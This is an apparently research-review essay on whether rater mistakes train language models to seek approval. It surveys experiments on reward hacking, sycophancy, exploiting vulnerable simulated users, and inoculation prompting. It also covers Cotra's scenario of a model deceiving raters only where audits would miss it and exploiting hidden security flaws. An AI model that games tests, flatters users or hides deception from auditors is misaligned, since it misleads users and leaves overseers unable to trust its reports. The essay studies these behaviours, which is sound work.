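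Behavior that looks like an attempt to impress a grader can have other causes. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, which describes its analysis as speculative, notes that current systems routinely hard-code expected test answers and play down problems in their work. It calls this misalignment "still somewhat incoherent" but argues that the misalignment increasingly resembles a drive to perform well in training and evaluations. A model with no interest in the grader might also do poor work on hard-to-check tasks, either because training never taught it to do better there or because it isn't trying very hard.

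### Training on feedback from simulated users

The experiments closest to human error use simulated people instead of automated tests to grade answers. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the simulated conversations that Williams, Carroll and colleagues had used. They trained 11 chatbots, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on feedback from users played by another language model. Half the users gave sound feedback, while the other half rewarded answers for short-sighted reasons, such as wanting an excuse to drink.

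The researchers measured how much more harmfully a chatbot behaved towards the second group than towards the first. They expected its safety training to offer some protection, and how much it offered depended on the situation. When the chatbot acted as a life coach and its instructions described the user's weaknesses, larger models exploited users less, with a correlation between size and harm of −0.84 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the chatbot was a general assistant and had to infer from a message's wording that the user wanted encouragement, larger models exploited users more, with a correlation of 0.81. Larger models also exploited users more on political questions, where the chatbot could flatter them by agreeing with their views, with a correlation of 0.72.

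Chatbots could score highly under flawed feedback without giving harmful answers. Some, especially larger ones in the life-coach setting, gave safer answers and still earned high ratings from the same users with bad judgment, perhaps by improving their tone or tailoring advice to the person.

The training method also mattered. Williams, Carroll and colleagues used only the best- and worst-rated conversations, so a single unusual harmful answer could have a large effect. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, a method that mainly reinforces what the model already does fairly often. They found that the model's initial good behaviour gave it some protection, consistent with the earlier discussion of exploration.

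The main limitation for the question of approval-seeking is that the researchers tested chatbots only in the situations used in training. They checked whether a chatbot distinguished between two kinds of user, but not whether one trained as a life coach also deferred to a grader about code or tax. A model that had learned only a list of exceptions could pass or fail their test. Simulated users whose feedback is flawed half the time also differ considerably from paid raters who make an occasional mistake.

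### From reward hacking to occasional human error

None of these studies isolates occasional human error as the cause of approval-seeking. The experiments with the strongest effects used automated graders, exploits that the researchers planted or knew about, or very heavy reinforcement learning.

Errors were far more frequent in Jose and Stastny's main experiment than occasional rater mistakes would be. Every problem had incorrect tests, so an honest solution earned nothing and a cheat earned full reward. In the earlier calculation with two competing strategies, predictable mistakes on 1 percent of questions gave approval-seeking a lead of 0.008 points per episode. If every question offered a full point for cheating and the other assumptions stayed the same, the lead would be 0.998 points, about 125 times as large. Mistakes on 1 percent of questions also leave the other 99 percent to reinforce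 honest answers, whereas Jose and Stastny's model had no such questions.

A model may also not realise that it is being rewarded for a human rater's mistake. A program that exits before its tests run is hard to mistake for a solution, and the researchers' hints had described the trick. But a chatbot that repeats the Great Wall myth may believe it. If wider misbehaviour depends on the model recognising that it has cheated, many wrongly rewarded answers would not cause it. Experiments on reward hacking are most relevant when a capable model knows the truth but tells a rater what the rater wants to hear, because that model is in much the same position as one that edits a test file.

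Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one model on ratings from the same people, correcting the predictable mistakes for only one copy. They would then give both copies documents that make opposing claims about what raters prefer on topics absent from training, and see which copy followed those preferences more. A third copy, trained with an equal number of random mistakes, would show whether the pattern of mistakes matters or only their number. The test would need questions with known answers, so that researchers could identify the mistakes, and enough training for a small advantage to have an effect.

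## Would removing nearly all rater errors be enough?

An approval-seeking model can earn less extra reward when raters make fewer predictable errors. In the earlier calculation with two competing strategies, the honest strategy won whenever raters made predictable errors on fewer than 0.2 percent of questions.

Ratings with no errors at all would remove the extra reward entirely, but they would not settle which motivation a model acquires.

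### Better-informed raters

In her *Appendices*, Cotra considers several ways to improve the ratings that Alex, the model in her scenario, receives. In one, developers could have well-informed people judge how Alex treats less-informed people. Alex might answer questions from people who believe the Earth is flat, while people who know it is round score its honesty. In her caricature of a longer chain, sixth-graders judge Alex's conversations with third-graders, ninth-graders judge its conversations with sixth-graders, and so on. Alex might learn that someone better informed is always judging, and decide that telling the truth is safest.

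Cotra accepts that this would probably stop some kinds of manipulation, but developers can't keep finding better-informed people, and Alex knows enough about its training to realise that. It could always behave as if the best raters its developers could plausibly employ were judging it, and deceive people only where those raters would be fooled too. In her example of the medieval Church training Alex, using only the Church's brightest scholars as raters would not have made complete honesty the best strategy.

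Cotra's reply implies that the penalty for approval-seeking in the two-strategy calculation would fall along with the error rate, because a model that always imagines the best available rater rarely gets caught. Suppose better raters cut predictable errors from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the penalty fell from 0.002 points to 0.0001. Approval-seeking would still score 0.0009 points more per question, but it would need about 770,000 episodes to reach even odds instead of 86,000.

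When few rater errors remain, approval-seeking scores better than honesty only if the model is very good at recognising those errors. Suppose the model gains a point whenever it exploits a real error and loses a point whenever it wrongly thinks it has found one. If raters err on 1 percent of questions, it comes out ahead only if it has false alarms on less than about 1 percent of the others. If they err on 0.1 percent, that limit falls to about 0.1 percent.

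Cotra's reply is therefore strongest for very capable models, the kind she was writing about, and for blind spots that are easy to recognise, such as a church's doctrine. It is weaker when the remaining errors are rare and scattered. Removing nearly all rater errors would also let honesty earn almost as much reward as approval-seeking, and Cotra conceded that training might produce an honest model in that case.

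### Demanding justification

Developers could also require Alex to justify its answers, for instance by giving a proof that people can easily check. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where a proof or demonstration can settle a question with little effort. In policy, economics and parts of biology, raters would have to judge arguments that leave much more room for interpretation. They might also be wrong about what counts as good evidence, as the medieval Church would have been in treating scripture or a papal declaration as decisive.

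In the two-strategy calculation, requiring proof makes approval-seeking less rewarding when a false proof would fail. Otherwise, it might give the model another chance to impress raters. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found that training on flawed rewards made a model's wrong arguments more convincing.

One possible remedy is *debate*, in which models argue over a hard claim until they have broken it down into claims simple enough for anyone to judge, such as "ice floats in water". In 2022 Cotra knew of only one systematic experiment on debate, which used people in place of models. The researchers concluded that dishonest debaters often had a winning strategy.

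The more recent *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports more encouraging results, but persuading a judge of the truth can still be difficult. In a side experiment, the researchers trained one model to comment on another's solutions and rewarded it only when it convinced a language-model judge of the correct verdict. Its reward rose slowly, which they took as a sign that the judge was hard to convince.

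### Penalising manipulation once someone discovers it

If developers discovered that Alex had lied to a rater, they could replace the reward with a large negative one and search for similar cases. They could also set traps, such as giving Alex an apparent chance to alter scores on the raters' website, and punish Alex for trying.

Cotra expects Alex to learn a narrower lesson than its developers intend. Alex would avoid manipulation that people might later discover, and aim for the reward that remains on record after all corrections.

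Suppose auditors recheck a random 5 percent of answers and catch every deception among them. If an undetected deception gains one point and a detected one loses k points, the average gain from deceiving is

0.95 − 0.05 × k

With a penalty above 19 points, deception lowers the model's expected reward. This holds only if the model can't tell which answers the auditors will recheck and the auditors can recognise deception. If they share the rater's mistake, they won't impose the penalty, however large it is.

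Auditors could look up whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but Cotra is more worried about deceptions that depend on something only the model knows. For example, Alex might find a security flaw that it can recognise only because it has learned things about computer hardware that its developers don't know. It could then be fairly confident that the flaw was not a trap. To remove all such opportunities, people would have to understand everything new Alex learns at about the same time it does, or read its intentions from its internal workings.

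It is also hard to know how many errors are left. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that even a complete record of training under an automated grader, including every question, answer, score and gradient, wouldn't let a monitor identify which accepted answers were correct, because different assignments of right and wrong would be consistent with the same record. Developers therefore need information from outside training, such as an independent check of the facts.

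### If every rating were correct

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth points out that even with all-knowing raters, an AI could end up wanting either "happy humans" or "ratings indicating happy humans". He expects the two aims to produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour outside it.

An earlier example in the dialogue shows how. Suppose developers put an AI in a simulation where it could lock people into mechanical suits that force them to press the thumbs-up button. The real raters would correctly mark this down. An AI that cares about people would refuse to do it, and so would an AI that cares about ratings, because it knows the real raters are watching. The correct rating therefore reinforces both. Outside the simulation, the AI that cares about ratings could put the real raters in the suits. Wentworth notes that this AI need not have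 deceived anyone in training or planned beyond a single episode.

Tyre then suggests that raters might only need to know everything the AI knows. Wentworth thinks that might be enough to make the ratings safe. But he thinks developers who could read an AI's thoughts that well should set its aims directly instead of training it on ratings. Raters who relied on reading its thoughts would also miss any harmful effects of its plans that it had not thought about, and training might favour an AI that avoided thinking about them.

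An experiment in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) shows the same kind of ambiguity on a much smaller scale. The researchers trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on examples in which a user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks if it is right. The assistant praises the user, confirms the answer and works through the problem. The user is right in every example, so every confirmation is true, but the model still learned to confirm wrong answers. The examples fitted "agree with the user" and "say what is true" equally well. The experiment shows that the model learned to defer to users, but not that it cared about a rater.

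Correct ratings also don't guarantee correct rewards, because a reward model trained on them can still misjudge unfamiliar answers. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning*, an Alignment Forum post, describes this problem.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tried to train a model to cheat without rewarding any cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which the researchers counted as a hack. They told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. With these instructions, it hacked 28 percent of the time.

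The researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model and their own inspection to remove any remaining hacks. This left 146 examples. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests and trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers and the reasoning that led to them.

After training, the model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than before. A model trained on honest answers with no change to the instructions hacked less often. The researchers report that their method produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction to pass the tests, so that model may have learned to hack only when told to.

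The researchers think the cause was the model's written reasoning. In half of the honest examples the model mentioned the tests, in 32 percent it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20 percent it noted that a test was wrong. In one example, it considered working around the incorrect tests before deciding to start with the correct logic. Training on such examples reinforced both honest answers and thinking about the tests.

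They also considered whether GPT-4o-mini had picked up a hidden trait from its own outputs. A different model would be unlikely to absorb such a trait. When they trained other OpenAI models on the same examples, hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. But every model hacked more than it would have after ordinary training on honest answers. So a hidden trait can't be the whole explanation, although it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

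For rater errors, the equivalent would be a chatbot that reasons, "This rater probably knows that the Wall isn't visible from the Moon, so I should correct the user." A perfectly accurate rating would reinforce both the correction and the habit of asking what the rater knows. The experiment makes this more plausible, but the researchers' instruction led the model to think about tests. In ordinary training, thoughts about raters would have to come from somewhere else. Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, and they confirmed it only on this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

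The experiment also doesn't show how much the visible reasoning mattered. Readers pointed out that the researchers could have tested this by training a model on the answers alone. If hacking had still risen, the cause would have to be in the answers.

Cotra suggests that developers could instruct raters to reward honest procedures rather than good results. If they could do this reliably, it would address the problem more directly than making the ratings of final answers more accurate.

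### Telling the model who is judging

Some methods leave the errors in the feedback and change what the model learns from them. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. When they deploy the model, they give it a description of a better evaluator than any used in training.

In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot, to say whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training:

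| User's answer | Reward if the model agrees | Reward if the model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

Agreeing with a wrong answer therefore earns more reward than correcting it when s is above 1, and less when s is below 1. A model that is given the value of s can learn when flattery earns more reward. After training, the researchers told the model that the evaluator's suggestibility was zero.

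It then wrongly agreed with users 21.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 47.9 percent for models trained without descriptions and 47.6 percent for models given shuffled descriptions. But only six of nine runs learned to use the descriptions well, and the other three stayed sycophantic. The original chatbot already agreed with 47.4 percent of wrong answers, so the flawed rewards had not made it noticeably worse. The reward rule may explain this. If s is spread evenly, its average is 1, so a model that can't see s earns the same on average whether it accepts or rejects a wrong answer.

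In about half of that range, honest responses also earned more reward than flattering ones, so the model only had to extend a pattern it had already seen. The researchers' other experiment was harder in this respect because all the political articles used for training leaned left or right. They labelled each article with its slant, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on them, and then asked it for unbiased writing. The labels raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8 to 64.8 percent. Without any of this training, the same model gave even-handed responses 82.0 percent of the time, though it refused to answer more often.

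Cotra had considered a simpler version of this idea, in which developers ask Alex to act as a very wise and ethical person would. She expected Alex to act as ordinary people imagine such a person would, because ordinary people would still be scoring it. Harris and colleagues avoid part of this objection by making the reward depend on the description. But no training example can come from a perfect evaluator, so the developer has to trust the model to extrapolate.

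The method also doesn't remove approval-seeking. The trained model became more sycophantic again when the researchers described a more permissive evaluator. It had learned to adapt to the evaluator described to it, and had behaved better because the researchers described a strict one. If a more capable model inferred that its real evaluators were lenient, the description might lose its effect.

### Asking for the fault

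Before training a model, Azarbal and colleagues deleted an instruction to hack, which made the model hack more. *Inoculation prompting* does the reverse. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, train the model on the flawed examples, and remove the instruction when they use the model. They hope the model will learn to misbehave only when asked.

Wichers and colleagues tried this in the experiment on greatest common divisors by adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training questions. This made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers later, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the task. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce sycophancy. In their programming experiment, a model trained entirely on hacks with a suitable instruction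 wrote correct solutions more often than it had before training.

Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the instruction works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising. In the toy model with one logit, the push from an imitated example is one minus the probability that the model already gives that answer. If an instruction to agree raises the model's rate of agreeing with a wrong user from 10 to 90 percent, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the example changes the model much less.

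Their experiments support this explanation. Instructions that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour had little effect. An instruction that relied on an invented fact, such as an assistant called Alice writing in capitals, worked only after the model had learned that fact. Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that brought out more of the behaviour before training generally gave better protection afterwards. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where the model followed the instructions at all.

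A model may refuse an instruction to misbehave, which could weaken the protection. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to bring out harmful behaviour, and suggests refusal as a possible reason. Refusal is probably less of a problem for flattery, since chatbots seldom decline to flatter.

Developers can use the method without finding every wrong rating. Wichers and colleagues also added their instructions to examples without the unwanted behaviour and found no significant loss of performance on the tasks, though one model became worse at following instructions. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), whose tests include sycophancy, instead recommends adding the instruction only to examples that show the unwanted behaviour alongside a desired one. Developers can follow this advice only if they know which examples those are.

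After inoculation, other instructions can also still trigger the unwanted behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a variant that uses an invented word to mark that behaviour. With an ordinary prompt, the trained model's misalignment score was 0.21 on the tests closest to its training. Cues suggesting a sandbox, a simulation or a quarantine raised it to 0.38, 0.43 and 0.51. Even negating the original instruction often brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that the prompts most likely to bring a behaviour back put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. That evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models.

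If developers inoculated a chatbot with the instruction "say whatever the rater will approve", it might therefore be honest in most conversations but start flattering again when a user mentions grading its answers. An evaluation that looked like training could also trigger the flattery.

Both 2025 papers trained models to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, an instruction to flatter could make the model flatter more often during training, giving raters more chances to reward flattery. Wichers and colleagues propose avoiding this by having the model answer without the instruction, then adding it only when updating the weights, but they did not test the method. Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments, described earlier, did use reinforcement learning. In them, a similar instruction limited the wider misbehaviour but not the hacking itself.
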